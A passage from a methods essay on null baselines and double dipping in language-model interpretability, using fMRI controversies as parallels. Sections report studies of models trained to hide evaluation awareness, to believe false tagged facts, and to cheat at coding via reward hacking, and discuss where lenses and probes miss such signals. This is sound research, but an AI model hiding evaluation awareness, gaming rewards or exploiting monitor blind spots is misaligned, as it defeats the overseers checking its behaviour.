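| J-lens, held-out data | 0.746 |
| Word counts from the text | 0.690 |
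| J-lens, matching prompts without hints, labels moved across | 0.591 |
| J-lens after removing the model's written reasoning | 0.620 |
| J-lens after removing a random span of text instead | 0.59 |

From prompts with no hint, the lens predicted hint-following slightly better than chance, scoring 0.591 with a reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter describes this score as chance and concludes that the lens didn't produce the expected false positives, but the interval excludes 0.5. The lens was probably picking up something about the questions, so the baseline for the main result should be nearer 0.59 than 0.5. The main result is still well above 0.59, which suggests that much of the signal did depend on the hint.

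The commenter also concludes that the signal remained after the written reasoning was removed. This is less convincing, because 0.620 is close to the score for prompts without hints. All these figures come from one study of one fairly small model, so they are a useful first measurement but not a general false-positive rate.

### Does the readout add anything to the text?

A readout can beat every control prompt and still provide only information that anyone could get from the text. A text-only baseline tests for this by predicting the same labels without activations. Its input should include only the text before the readout position, since the lens has no access to later text.

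The commenter's baseline used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that appear in few documents. The lens scored 0.056 higher, less than the margin the commenter had set in advance. A language model that read the transcript would probably be a harder baseline to beat. A text classifier learns from labelled examples, however, so a lens with a fixed word list that only matched it would have done so with less supervision.

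The lens could also catch cases that the text baseline misses. To test this, a researcher can group prompts with similar text-baseline scores and shuffle the lens scores within each group. Shuffling keeps most of the information the lens shares with the baseline and removes the rest. If the real lens scores predict the labels better than the shuffled ones, the lens adds information to that baseline, even if it predicts less well than the baseline on its own. The groups must be narrow, or differences in the text within them will look like a contribution from the lens.

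### Detecting unspoken evaluation awareness

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised a prompt as an evaluation, but not to mention this recognition in its written reasoning. The sign gave them a label for every prompt. They fitted J-lenses and probes on the original model, which had not learned what the sign meant, and applied them to the trained model.

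The table gives AUCs at the last token before the reasoning. One J-lens score takes the score for evaluation words such as *exam* and *benchmark* and subtracts the score for deployment words such as *customer*. The other uses Anthropic's word choices, *fictional* and *simulation*. The trained probe was trained on passages where the original model mentioned evaluation, and the prompt-pair probe was built from 16 pairs of statements about talking to a user or an evaluator.

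| Benchmark | J-lens, evaluation minus deployment | J-lens, Anthropic's words | Trained probe | Prompt-pair probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with test cues) | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.443 |
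| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.485 |

No method was reliable on all four benchmarks. Anthropic's words may have done badly because they suit staged scenarios, whereas this model mostly used the sign for prompts that resembled exam questions. The longer word list's lead is somewhat inflated because its score was the best of 22 J-lens scores.

The BBH results show why a text baseline is necessary. The BBH prompts begin with either *Answer* or *Make*, and this word alone predicts the label with an AUC of 0.973, higher than anything in the table. At that word, the J-lens scores had AUCs of 0.975 for the longer list and 0.022 for Anthropic's words. An AUC of 0.022 separates the labels as well as 0.978 does, but in reverse. The activation there reflects little besides which of the two words it is, so almost any score that differs between them will separate the labels in one direction or the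 other.

WildChat has no such fixed format, so the 0.821 result is more interesting. The natural comparison is a word-count classifier trained on similar conversations. That classifier might do well just by detecting multiple-choice questions.

For the probes, Donnelly and colleagues also tested 12 neutral directions, choosing layers for them the same way. The 95th percentile of their AUCs had a median of 0.692 across the benchmarks, higher than the trained probe's 0.661. This comparison is somewhat strict, since a direction that does well on one benchmark by luck won't usually do well on all four. The 95th percentile is also rough because it comes from only 12 directions. The J-lens's 0.717 needs a separate null, made from unrelated word lists with the same choice among 22 scores.

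An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The best version tested had a median AUC of 0.632. The same model without this training reached 0.580 with as many versions to choose from, so the training added little.

The study's system prompts could provide a better control for the J-lens. The model used the sign for 62.1% of WildChat messages when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation, and for 0.2% when it said the interaction was not an evaluation. Both prompts mention evaluation and the user's message is the same, so a J-lens score that distinguished them would be detecting more than the mention of evaluation.

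## Double dipping: choosing layers, words and concepts on the data that test them

Any of these null baselines, from random directions to control prompts, can fail if the researcher looks at the readouts before deciding what to test. Suppose a researcher scrolls through the readouts for the bereavement message, notices *grief* at layer 22 on the full stop, then compares its score with those of 999 surrogates at the same layer and position. The p-value will be too small because the researcher picked the place where the real message happened to score high and didn't do the same for each surrogate.

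Neuroscientists call this double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues define it as using one data set both to choose what to analyse and to analyse it. That same year, researchers publicly disputed how much of the neuroscience literature it had distorted.

### A dead salmon and some very high correlations

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, for a difference between photographs and rest. At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels passed. Chance alone would produce about eight on average, and smoothing the images makes false positives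 cluster, so 16 is unremarkable. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

All the major software packages offered such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of the 2008 brain-scanning papers in *NeuroImage* used them, and 60% of those in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*. At one conference session, nine of 42 posters did.

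Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, pointed out that noise in questionnaires and brain scans limits how well the two can correlate. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a scan 0.7, even a perfect underlying relationship should give a correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. Published studies often reported higher correlations than that, and one reported 0.96.

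Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations. Of the 53 who replied, 28 described much the same procedure. They had correlated questionnaire scores with the activity in every voxel, kept the voxels where the correlation was high, and reported the correlation in those voxels.

This procedure finds high correlations in pure noise. With 10 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.72 to pass a one-sided test at p < 0.01, so every voxel that passes has a correlation at least that high. Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 such experiments with 10,000 voxels of random numbers each, and got strong correlations and convincing scatter plots. They also compared the prices of 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days with the temperature on an Alaskan island, averaged the best matches, and got a correlation of −0.87.

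Selection can also create a difference between two groups. In one study that Vul and colleagues discuss, researchers picked a location in the insula, a brain region, because its activity correlated with jealousy in men, and a location in another region because its activity correlated with jealousy in women. The insula location had a correlation of 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and the other location showed the reverse, but choosing locations this way would have given the same pattern in random data.

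A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a Cambridge neuroscience unit, shows that double dipping can produce a false difference even when the selection and the test make different comparisons. It selects voxels that respond more to condition A than to condition D, then compares A with B, which have identical true effects. The difference between A and B is significant at p < 0.01 because the selection favours voxels where noise raised the response to A. A lens researcher would make the same mistake by choosing the layer where a finished chatbot shows *grief* most strongly and then comparing the chatbot with the base model at that layer.

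The problem also occurred outside studies of personality. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one case of double dipping in 42% of them (Jarrett, 2009).

### What the replies settled

Vul and colleagues first circulated their article under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) that the studies had used a valid method with only one inferential step. In their account, the researchers had tested the whole brain with a threshold meant to account for the number of tests, and the correlations they reported afterwards only described the voxels that passed. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, also thought the criticism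 was overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods. Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds.

Much of the disagreement came from running together two errors:

- **Too many tests.** Some tests will pass by chance, so the researcher reports effects that don't exist. A correction for the number of tests prevents this.
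- **A biased effect size.** An effect that the researcher selected for being large will usually look larger than it is, even if it is real. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help, and a stricter threshold can make the bias worse, because only the most exaggerated estimates pass.

The salmon illustrates the first error, and Vul and colleagues were mainly concerned with the second. Their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009) reports that the commentators, including the critics, accepted that correlations calculated this way are too high. Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search of the whole brain can show that a correlation exists, but maintained that some corrections were faulty, including a minimum cluster size that noise would almost always pass.

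Nobody established how large the inflation usually was. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to 0.56, cutting the share of variance explained from 66% to 31%. They also noted that 66 of the 78 correlations above their ceiling came from the circular procedure.

The claim that the printed correlations were only descriptions is hard to accept in full, because at least one paper based an argument on the size of such a correlation. Vul and colleagues quote this earlier paper, co-written by Lieberman, which reported that brain activity explained 74% of the variance in a measure and a questionnaire only 16%, and presented this as a reason to prefer brain scans.

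### Where selection enters lens and probe work

A lens gives researchers at least as many choices as a brain scan.

| Choice | Example of double dipping |
|---|---|
| Layer | Reporting the layer where *grief* ranks highest |
| Position | Settling on the full stop after finding nothing at the comma |
| Top-k cut-off | Counting the top 20 words because *sympathy* came 17th |
| Word list | Adding *mourning* after seeing it in a readout |
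| Prompt | Dropping the messages that "didn't work" |
| Lens | Switching to the J-lens after the logit lens shows nothing |
| Figure | Printing the clearest of 200 examples without mentioning the rest |

Most of these choices seem sensible at the time. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes an early study that picked its time windows after inspecting the recorded waves, which closely parallels choosing layers. It commends the study for disclosing this. More often, researchers alternate between plotting and testing for months, until they can't remember which came first.

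#### 18,000 looks

Suppose a researcher applies a lens to a 50-token message in a 36-layer model and checks the scores of 10 words at every layer and token. That gives 36 × 50 × 10 = 18,000 scores. If each score has a valid p-value and the message has nothing to do with any of the words, about 18 scores will still have p < 0.001.

The average stays at 18 however the looks are related, but the hits won't be spread evenly. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a word that scores high by chance at layer 20 will often score high at layers 19 and 21 too. If the looks came in groups of 12 that passed or failed together, the average message would have 1.5 groups of hits, and about 22% of messages would have none. A run of 12 adjacent layers that all show *grief* would then be the result of one chance event, even though it looks like strong confirmation.

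*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a BERT model with random weights to demonstrate the problem. The study correlated the principal components of each layer's activations with whether a film review was positive or negative. Several combinations of layer and component passed p < 0.05 without correction. The study calls this the easy case, because the correlations were weak and a standard correction should remove them.

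#### The best of 32 layers

Probes have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers, none of which contains the property in question, so the true AUC is 0.5 everywhere. With 100 positive and 100 negative test examples, each measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.04. The highest of 32 independent normal draws is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer will have an average AUC of

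0.5 + 2.07 × 0.04 = 0.58.

The best layer would pass a one-sided 5% test about 81% of the time if it were judged as the only layer tested. The threshold would have to rise from 0.566 to about 0.618 to account for the search over layers.

Real layers aren't independent, which reduces the inflation. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The best layer then averages 0.54 when ρ = 0.75 and 0.53 when ρ = 0.9.

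The bias remains even when the effect is real. If the true AUC were 0.65 at all 32 layers, with the same independent noise, the best layer would average about 0.73. It would nearly always pass the corrected threshold, correctly showing that the property is readable. But 0.73 would overstate how readable it is, and a later study that measured 0.65 at the same layer might look like a failed replication.

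### Choosing before testing

The simplest remedy is to write down the layers, positions, exact tokens, cut-off and lens before producing any readouts. The words can come from a thesaurus, an earlier study, or a language model that hasn't seen the results. The layers can come from published work on the same model, or from tests on a different concept whose correct readout is already known.

#### Splitting the data

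A researcher who doesn't know enough to choose a layer, position and word list in advance can use part of the data to choose them. With 100 bereavement messages and their controls, the researcher can explore 50 pairs freely, write down one choice of each, and then calculate the test statistic once on the other 50. Because the exploration never uses the second 50 pairs, both the test and the effect size calculated on them are free of selection bias.

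Vul and colleagues first recommended splitting each participant's scans into halves, but later accepted that splitting the participants might be necessary for results that generalise. The equivalent for a lens is to split by message, not by token. Tokens from one message share its topic and wording, so a word that fits the first half of a message by accident may fit the second half too. Paraphrases of a message should stay in the same half of the data for the same reason.

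*Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* shows why a finding from one half of the data should be tested on the other. It searched the whole brain in half of its sample, adjusted for the number of tests, and found that social ideology was negatively related to the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex. This prediction was registered publicly before the other half was analysed. The relationship did not replicate there or appear in the full sample.

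Splitting the data reduces statistical power, but this matters less for a language model than for a brain scan, because writing 50 more messages is much cheaper than scanning 50 more people.

#### Nesting the choice inside cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every example for testing without letting any example influence its own test. The researcher divides the messages into five groups and sets one aside. The researcher then compares layers by running a second, inner round of cross-validation on only the other four groups, picks the best layer, and trains a probe at that layer on the same four groups. The probe then predicts the labels of the group set aside. The researcher repeats this with each group in turn and averages the five scores.

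A common mistake is to cross-validate the probe at every layer and then report the best score. Each layer's score is unbiased on its own, but the best one is biased because it was chosen using all the labels, as in the example with 32 layers.

Because the five rounds may pick different layers, the average score describes the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe, not any one layer. If the choices range from layer 9 to layer 30, there is little reason to call any single layer the place where the model represents the property. The five rounds share training data, so their scores aren't independent. To get a p-value, the researcher therefore shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

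### Repeating the search on every surrogate

Splitting isn't possible when there is only one message, for example when researchers are investigating a single incident. They can still search everywhere, provided that every surrogate gets the same search. Thomas Nichols and Andrew Holmes set out this approach for brain scans in 2002. For the 18,000 looks, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the score for every layer, position and word in the real message, and record the highest.
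2. Do the same for each surrogate, such as a message of similar length in which nobody has died, again recording only the highest score.
3. Count the surrogates whose highest score is at least as high as the real one, and calculate the p-value from that count as before.

A surrogate's highest score may come from a different word and layer than the real message's. The method tests whether the best result from the real message is better than the best result from the same search on messages without the claimed content. If the 18,000 scores were independent and normal, the highest would average about four standard deviations above the mean, so a score of three standard deviations would be unremarkable.

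The scores must be on a common scale. If scores vary twice as much at layer 30 as at layer 15, the highest will nearly always come from layer 30, and the test will miss a real effect at layer 15. To standardize the scores for each look, the researcher can subtract their mean across the real message and all the surrogates, then divide by their standard deviation across the same set. The surrogates must also match the real message in length, because a longer message offers more places to search.

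The alternative is a Bonferroni correction, which for 18,000 looks lowers a 5% threshold to 0.0000028. Since m surrogates can't give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), reaching that threshold would take about 360,000 surrogates. The maximum method needs only 19 to reach 0.05, and 999 give a much more precise p-value. It is also less conservative when the looks are correlated. The surrogates' scores are correlated across neighbouring layers as the real ones are, so the method accounts for the correlation without a separate estimate.

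The choice between Bonferroni and the maximum method can decide whether any result could pass the test. The nine matched pairs of bereavement messages and controls allow only 512 ways to swap the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. If the researcher searches 36 layers and 10 words at the full stop, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.00014, which no result could reach. With the maximum method, the researcher recalculates the average difference for all 360 combinations after each swap and keeps the largest. A strong effect can then reach p = 0.002. This takes almost no extra computing because the readouts stay the same.

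The researcher has to repeat the whole search on each surrogate, including everything they tried on the real message. Someone who tried three lenses and reports one has to use all three on each surrogate. The method corrects only for the number of tests. The winning score is still biased upwards, so the researcher has to use new messages to estimate its size.

#### Conditioning on the selection

Selective inference takes another approach and calculates the p-value given that the result was selected. Suppose a researcher follows up only scores more than three standard deviations above the null mean, and one comes out at 3.2. The usual p-value is 0.0007. But a normal variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so among null results that pass the filter, about half would be at least 3.2:

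0.00069 / 0.00135 = 0.51.

A score of 4 would have a conditional p-value of 0.023. This p-value is for a single filtered result, so a researcher who follows up 10 such scores still has to correct for 10 tests.

This method doesn't need new data, but the researcher must be able to state the selection rule exactly, as with a fixed threshold. It doesn't work if the researcher scrolled through readouts until something looked interesting, because nobody can calculate the probability of that selection under the null.

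### A case: does the model believe what it is told?

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true, even a false one. The trained model often acted on the false statements, but it might still have registered them as false, so they used a J-lens to check.

Their test statistic is the number of "falsity words" among the lens's top ten tokens, averaged over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. The table gives the scores at the end of the tag. Each single-fact model learned one false fact from thousands of documents about it.

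| Model | Statement in the tag | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Single-fact | The false fact it learned | 0.006 |
| Single-fact | False facts that other models learned | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained | False | 0.013 |
| Tag-trained | True | 0.010 |

Sutradhar and Roger don't report fixing the word list or the range of layers beforehand, so both could have come from looking at the results. The list has 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones, and they "mined" the Chinese words from the model's reasoning. They included Chinese because the lens's readouts contained it, so they had evidently seen some readouts before they finished the list. Six of the English words are forms of *confuse* and *misunderstand*, which aren't obvious synonyms for *false*. They also don't explain why the average uses only layers 16 to 28 when the lens covered 8 to 32.

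If the words came from the original model's reasoning, the list would suit the way that model expresses doubt. A trained model that expressed doubt in other words would then seem to believe the statement. The usual worry about double dipping is that it produces false detections, but here the worry is that it hides doubt, because the main claim is that doubt is absent.

Even so, selection is unlikely to explain the main contrast. The original model's score for false statements is about 40 times the tag-trained model's. If the original had scored zero at all 12 layers outside the chosen range, its average over all 25 layers would still be 0.278. The paper also plots the scores layer by layer, so readers don't have to rely on the chosen range.

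The comparisons within models are even more persuasive. Single-fact models scored near zero for the fact they had learned and 0.324 for facts they hadn't, with the same words and layers. If the list had missed the words that signal doubt in these models, both scores would have been low.

Sutradhar and Roger also fitted a separate lens to each trained model, in case training had changed the activations in a way that the original lens couldn't read. The difference in the tag between false and true statements remained tiny, at most 0.004.

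A check with false statements from an older, unrelated data set gave more mixed results. The original model scored 1.46 with these statements in the tag and 1.74 with them elsewhere in the system prompt. The trained models scored at most 0.01 in the tag, as expected, but only 0.31 to 0.34 outside it. The lens can therefore still detect falsity in these models, which supports the method. But training also lowered the score for statements outside the tag, so part of the fall inside it may not reflect belief in the tagged statement.

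The last check compared the lens's falsity scores with the model's behavior. For each of 80 false facts, the researchers measured how often the model still asserted the fact after a user had challenged it twice. After a further stage of training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, the model was less likely to keep asserting facts with higher falsity scores (correlation −0.37). This result remains significant after correcting for having tested two models. Before that stage, the correlation was 0.03 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.26). The lens distinguishes the original model from the trained ones, but there is much less evidence that it can identify which facts a given model holds firmly.

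The low falsity scores seem well supported, but their size is uncertain. Choosing the words and layers using 40 of the facts and reporting the score on the other 40 would remove most of the doubt about selection. Testing matched lists of other evaluative words, such as *unlikely* or *strange*, would show whether the training had suppressed judgement in general.

### Exploring openly

Browsing readouts is still useful, because a lens can bring up a concept that nobody thought to list. Researchers would lose that advantage if they had to name the words in advance.

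Exploration is also efficient when a test follows it. Suppose the 18,000 looks produce 20 hits, of which 18 are accidents and two are real. Testing all 20 on new messages, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, leaves less than a 5% chance that any of the accidents passes. Because the search has reduced the number of hypotheses to correct for from 18,000 to 20, the real effects have a good chance of passing with a modest number of messages.

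It is a mistake to present the 20 hits, or the best of them, as if they had already passed such a test. An honest label takes a sentence or two. For the grief example, it might read: "We found this readout by inspecting 10 words at 36 layers and 50 positions in each of 40 messages, and it was the clearest case. *Grief* reached the top ten in six of the 40, and we have not tested it on new messages." Readers can then see that the finding is a lead worth following, and roughly how many other places the researchers looked.

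## Checking the null and running a complete test

Even if a researcher fixes the word list in advance and repeats the search on every surrogate, the p-values can be wrong, because the surrogates may differ from real activations in some way that affects the score. The researcher can check for this by running the whole test on inputs where the right answer is already known.

### Counting false positives

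To check the null, researchers can run the complete test on 1,000 inputs that lack the effect, such as messages in which nobody has died, treating each in turn as the real case. Every run uses the same lens, word list, search and surrogates, and produces a p-value. If the null is right, the p-values will be uniformly distributed, with about 5% at or below 0.05 and about half at or below 0.5.

With 1,000 runs at the 5% level, the expected number of false positives is 50, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 6.9, so a count from about 37 to 63 is consistent with correct calibration. The brain-map benchmark from NiSpace works the same way with 500 unrelated pairs of maps, and accepts rates between 3.1% and 6.9%. Much smaller checks are nearly useless. With 20 runs, a correct test would nearly always give three or fewer false positives, but a test whose true error rate is 15%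 would also do so about 65% of the time.

The inputs have to be real activations that were not used to build the surrogates. A random-direction null tested on random directions will appear perfectly calibrated whether or not it is calibrated for real activations. The inputs should also come from different messages, since 1,000 tokens from 20 messages amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent runs.

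If the check fails, a histogram of the p-values often shows why. For a one-sided test:

| Where there are too many p-values | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Near both 0 and 1 | The surrogates' scores vary too little |
| In the middle | The surrogates' scores vary too much |
| Near 0 only | The surrogates' scores are too low on average |
| Near 1 only | The surrogates' scores are too high on average |

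If the surrogates' scores have half the standard deviation they should, 1,000 runs will give about 205 false positives.

A null can also have the wrong average. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), which isn't an interpretability study, compared each of its AUCs with the AUCs from 512 shuffles of the data. The shuffled AUCs averaged almost exactly 0.5 in three of the four analyses, but 0.436 in the fourth. The study's effect size is the real AUC minus this average, so the effect in the fourth analysis is 0.064 larger than if 0.5 were subtracted. The study treats this difference as inflation, but it might be a proper correction if something in the method also lowers the real AUC. Running the analysis on data with no effect would show which it is.

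When an artificial null fails the check, the best replacement may be the real inputs used to check it. Their scores already form a null distribution, but the researcher then needs a fresh set of inputs to check the new null.

### Planting a concept

A program that ignored the activation and returned a random number between 0 and 1 would pass the calibration check. So the researcher also needs to know the test's power, which is how often it finds a concept that is there.

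You can measure the test's power by adding a concept vector for grief, at several strengths, to activations from ordinary messages, running the whole test, and counting how often it gives p ≤ 0.05 at each strength. The table gives the results to expect, assuming that scores are independent and normal and that the concept raises the score in only one place.

| Rise in score, in standard deviations | Layer and position fixed in advance | Search over 750 lists |
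|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 8% |
| 3 | 91% | 25% |
| 4 | 99% | 60% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 89% |

Searching everywhere makes a modest effect harder to detect. The loss of power is smaller in practice, because neighbouring layers have similar scores and a real concept usually shows up at several of them.

A vector built without the lens is a fairer choice to plant than the J-lens vector for *grief*. Adding α times the J-lens vector v to an activation raises the score for *grief*, before normalisation, by α|v|², so the lens is bound to respond. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds concept vectors by taking the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component of these vectors accounted for a median of only 6–7% of their variance, so a planted J-lens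 vector would be a much cleaner signal than the model's own representation of a concept.

*Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* used vectors of the same kind to check a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe activations in text. The autoencoder named all 24 planted concepts, and random Gaussian vectors gave no reading. That is a good result for strong signals, but a researcher also needs to know how weak a signal can get before the method misses it. Gurnee and colleagues varied the strength when they injected 100 concepts, but they measured whether the model could report the concept rather than whether a lens could read it.

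Researchers can also plant a signal through the text. "We buried my grandmother in March" and "My grandmother is no longer with us" both report a death without the word *died*. The researcher can't set the signal's strength exactly, but the model produces the signal itself.

### What a failed test means

If a test detects planted effects of three standard deviations 91% of the time but detects nothing in the real messages, those messages are unlikely to contain an effect of that size in the form the researcher planted. The model could still represent bereavement in a form the lens can't read.

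The best-studied case is the function vector, a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when a researcher adds it to the residual stream. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks, with eight phrasings of each, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each vector was the average last-token activation over 15 prompts with worked examples, minus the average over 15 prompts without them.

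Nadaf added the vectors at different layers and eight or more strengths, and kept the best accuracy. The logit lens was applied to prompts with no worked examples and no added vector, and its score was how often the right token appeared in the top ten at the best layer. Accuracy above 10% counted as success for either method. That gives 72 combinations of task and model:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
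|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected that the lens could read some answers where steering failed, but found more cases where steering worked and the lens could not read the answer. In the base version of Llama, steering produced the right capital 88.0% of the time, while the lens never did better than 5.6%.

Applying the lens to the function vectors was no more informative. Vectors that steered the model with over 90% accuracy had top tokens such as *deo*, *aber* and *oman*, so a researcher judging them by those tokens would have discarded vectors that worked. On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers for any input in the task, depending on the model.

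#### The tuned lens and a more flexible probe

The logit lens might have failed because middle layers use different coordinates, so Nadaf repeated the test with a tuned lens. This check lists 14 steerable but unreadable cases, rather than the 10 in the main table, and 13 of them remained unreadable. The exception rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. However, this tuned lens could only rescale each coordinate and add a constant. The usual kind has a full matrix, which lets it also correct for rotation, so the check is weaker evidence against the coordinate explanation than 13 out of 14 suggests. The study didn't test the J-lens, which came out later.

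A two-layer neural network trained as a probe did better, recovering the answer in five of the original 10 cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the probe's top ten included the right letter 91.2% of the time, against 34.6% for a control task with shuffled labels and 8.1% for the logit lens. On the colours of objects, the probe's score of 82–88% would have looked like a success without the control, which scored 88–99%. There are so few colours that a top-ten list of common ones is nearly always right.

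#### How strong is the evidence?

The 10 cases are weaker evidence than they look. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. The lens's best score for capitals in Llama, 5.6%, came at the last of the model's 32 layers, so the expected token was rarely among the unsteered model's ten most likely next tokens. Either the model wasn't about to give the answer or the scoring missed it, so the low score doesn't show that the answer was hidden from the lens.

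Steering got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five, while the lens got credit only if the answer was the very next token. In the three of 10 cases where the answer was a first letter, any output containing the right letter would count. The baselines were prompts without steering. A random vector with the same choice of layers and strengths would have been a useful addition.

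The unreadable function vectors and the five answers that only the probe recovered are more convincing, because they show that a model can use a vector, or hold information, that the logit lens can't decode into words. A failed lens test therefore supports the conclusion that, in the places searched, this lens found no more than the null would give. Concluding that the model doesn't represent bereavement would require probes and interventions to fail too.

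### Matching the null to the claim

| Claim | Null to beat | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| This direction means X | Directions fitted to shuffled labels, and to irrelevant concepts | The examples and the fitting method |
| This activation holds X now | Activations from control prompts with the same key words, and lists of other related words | The lens and the whole search |
| Training produced X | The same model after equally long training without X | The text that both models read |
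| The lens shows more than the text | Lens scores shuffled among prompts with similar text-baseline scores | Whatever the text alone can predict |
| One lens beats another | The two lenses' results swapped at random within each prompt | The activations, target words and rule for success |

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests claims about a direction against two nulls, which go through the same fitting and intervention as the real direction. Covariance-matched directions test whether any typical direction would change the result, and shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone would change it. The study also reports that its shuffle is flawed because relabelling each example separately connects more pairs of answer options than the real data do. The shuffled data therefore differ from the real data in structure as well as meaning.

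#### Claims about training

One experiment shows why the choice of comparison model matters. Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, and the model then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Gurnee and colleagues counted words such as *fake*, *trick* and *secretly* in J-lens readouts at the start of the model's replies to 40 ordinary coding prompts. Readouts from a clean model contained essentially none of these words, but they were already common after the training on documents, before any reinforcement learning.

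Comparing the final model with the clean one shows that training changed the readout, but not that learning to cheat changed it, because training on documents about cheating was enough to produce much of the effect. The model trained only on those documents is the better null for testing whether learning to cheat had an effect, and the count rose further after reinforcement learning. Nanda raises a related worry that narrow fine-tuning can leave a model always representing the subject of its training data.

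When each model is read with its own lens, a difference between models can come from the lens as well as from the training. To separate these effects, *DANGERLENS* (2026) kept 800 prompts and each model's saved responses fixed while it replaced each model's own J-lens with a shared J-lens, a logit lens or, at one model size, a J-lens fitted on different text. But its 95% intervals come from resampling prompts, with one training run per model size. They don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs, and a claim about a training method needs several runs.

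#### Claims that one lens is better

Which lens is better depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests, the J-lens had an advantage at recovering intermediate concepts. It was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token, and the tuned lens was the best.

*The Elephant in the Question* (2026), which studies models that handle both text and pictures, sets up the comparison well. It applied three lenses to the same activations and fitted the tuned lens and J-lens on the same 200 passages. It scored every lens by the same rule, counting a success when the first token of any spelling of an object's name reached the top ten.

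Only prompts on which two lenses disagree provide evidence of a difference between them. If the J-lens finds 12 concepts that the logit lens misses, and the logit lens finds 4 that the J-lens misses, randomly swapping the two lenses' results within each prompt gives p = 0.038, however many prompts they agree on.

Applying the same scoring rule to every lens can still favour one of them. Anthropic counted a concept as recovered if it ranked high enough at any layer. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a random top-100 list contains a given word 0.2% of the time. A lens whose list stays the same across 25 layers has one chance of a random match, while a lens whose lists are unrelated has 25 and succeeds 4.9% of the time. To correct for this, researchers can estimate each lens's chance rate by rescoring it with the target concepts swapped between prompts, then compare how far each lens exceeds its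 own rate.

### The grief example from claim to result

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has seen grief words in the activation readout at the full stop after "My grandmother died in March" and wants to test the finding on new messages.

The claim is that the model represents the user's bereavement at that full stop, not just the associations of the words in the sentence. The test statistic is again T, the mean log-probability of the grief words minus that of the control words. The researcher fixes the exact tokens, writes 40 new messages about different deaths, and averages T over the messages.

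The researcher uses layers from 38% to 92% of the model's depth, where Gurnee and colleagues found persistent, abstract content in J-lens readouts. The researcher doesn't know which part of this band or which lens to use, so they try the J-lens and the logit lens on each third of the band. This gives six combinations, so the test uses the largest of their standardised scores, taken separately for the real messages and for each surrogate.

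The test uses five nulls, each with 999 surrogates. Two replace the activations with random directions, and one replaces the grief words with other groups of related words. The last two swap labels within pairs of a message and its control. In one, the control keeps the message's key words, as in "My grandmother's phone died in March". In the other, the control reports bad news without a death, as in "My grandmother had a stroke in March".

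To check calibration, a script generates 1,000 separate sets of 40 messages about neutral events, such as "My grandmother retired in March". The control for that message is "My grandmother's gardener retired in March", so the two differ in grammar the same way the real pair does. For the bad-news null, the control is a second neutral event.

The table shows the differences in T for the J-lens on the middle third of the band, because it gives the largest standardised score against every null.

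| Null | Real T minus average null T | p-value | False positives in 1,000 neutral runs |
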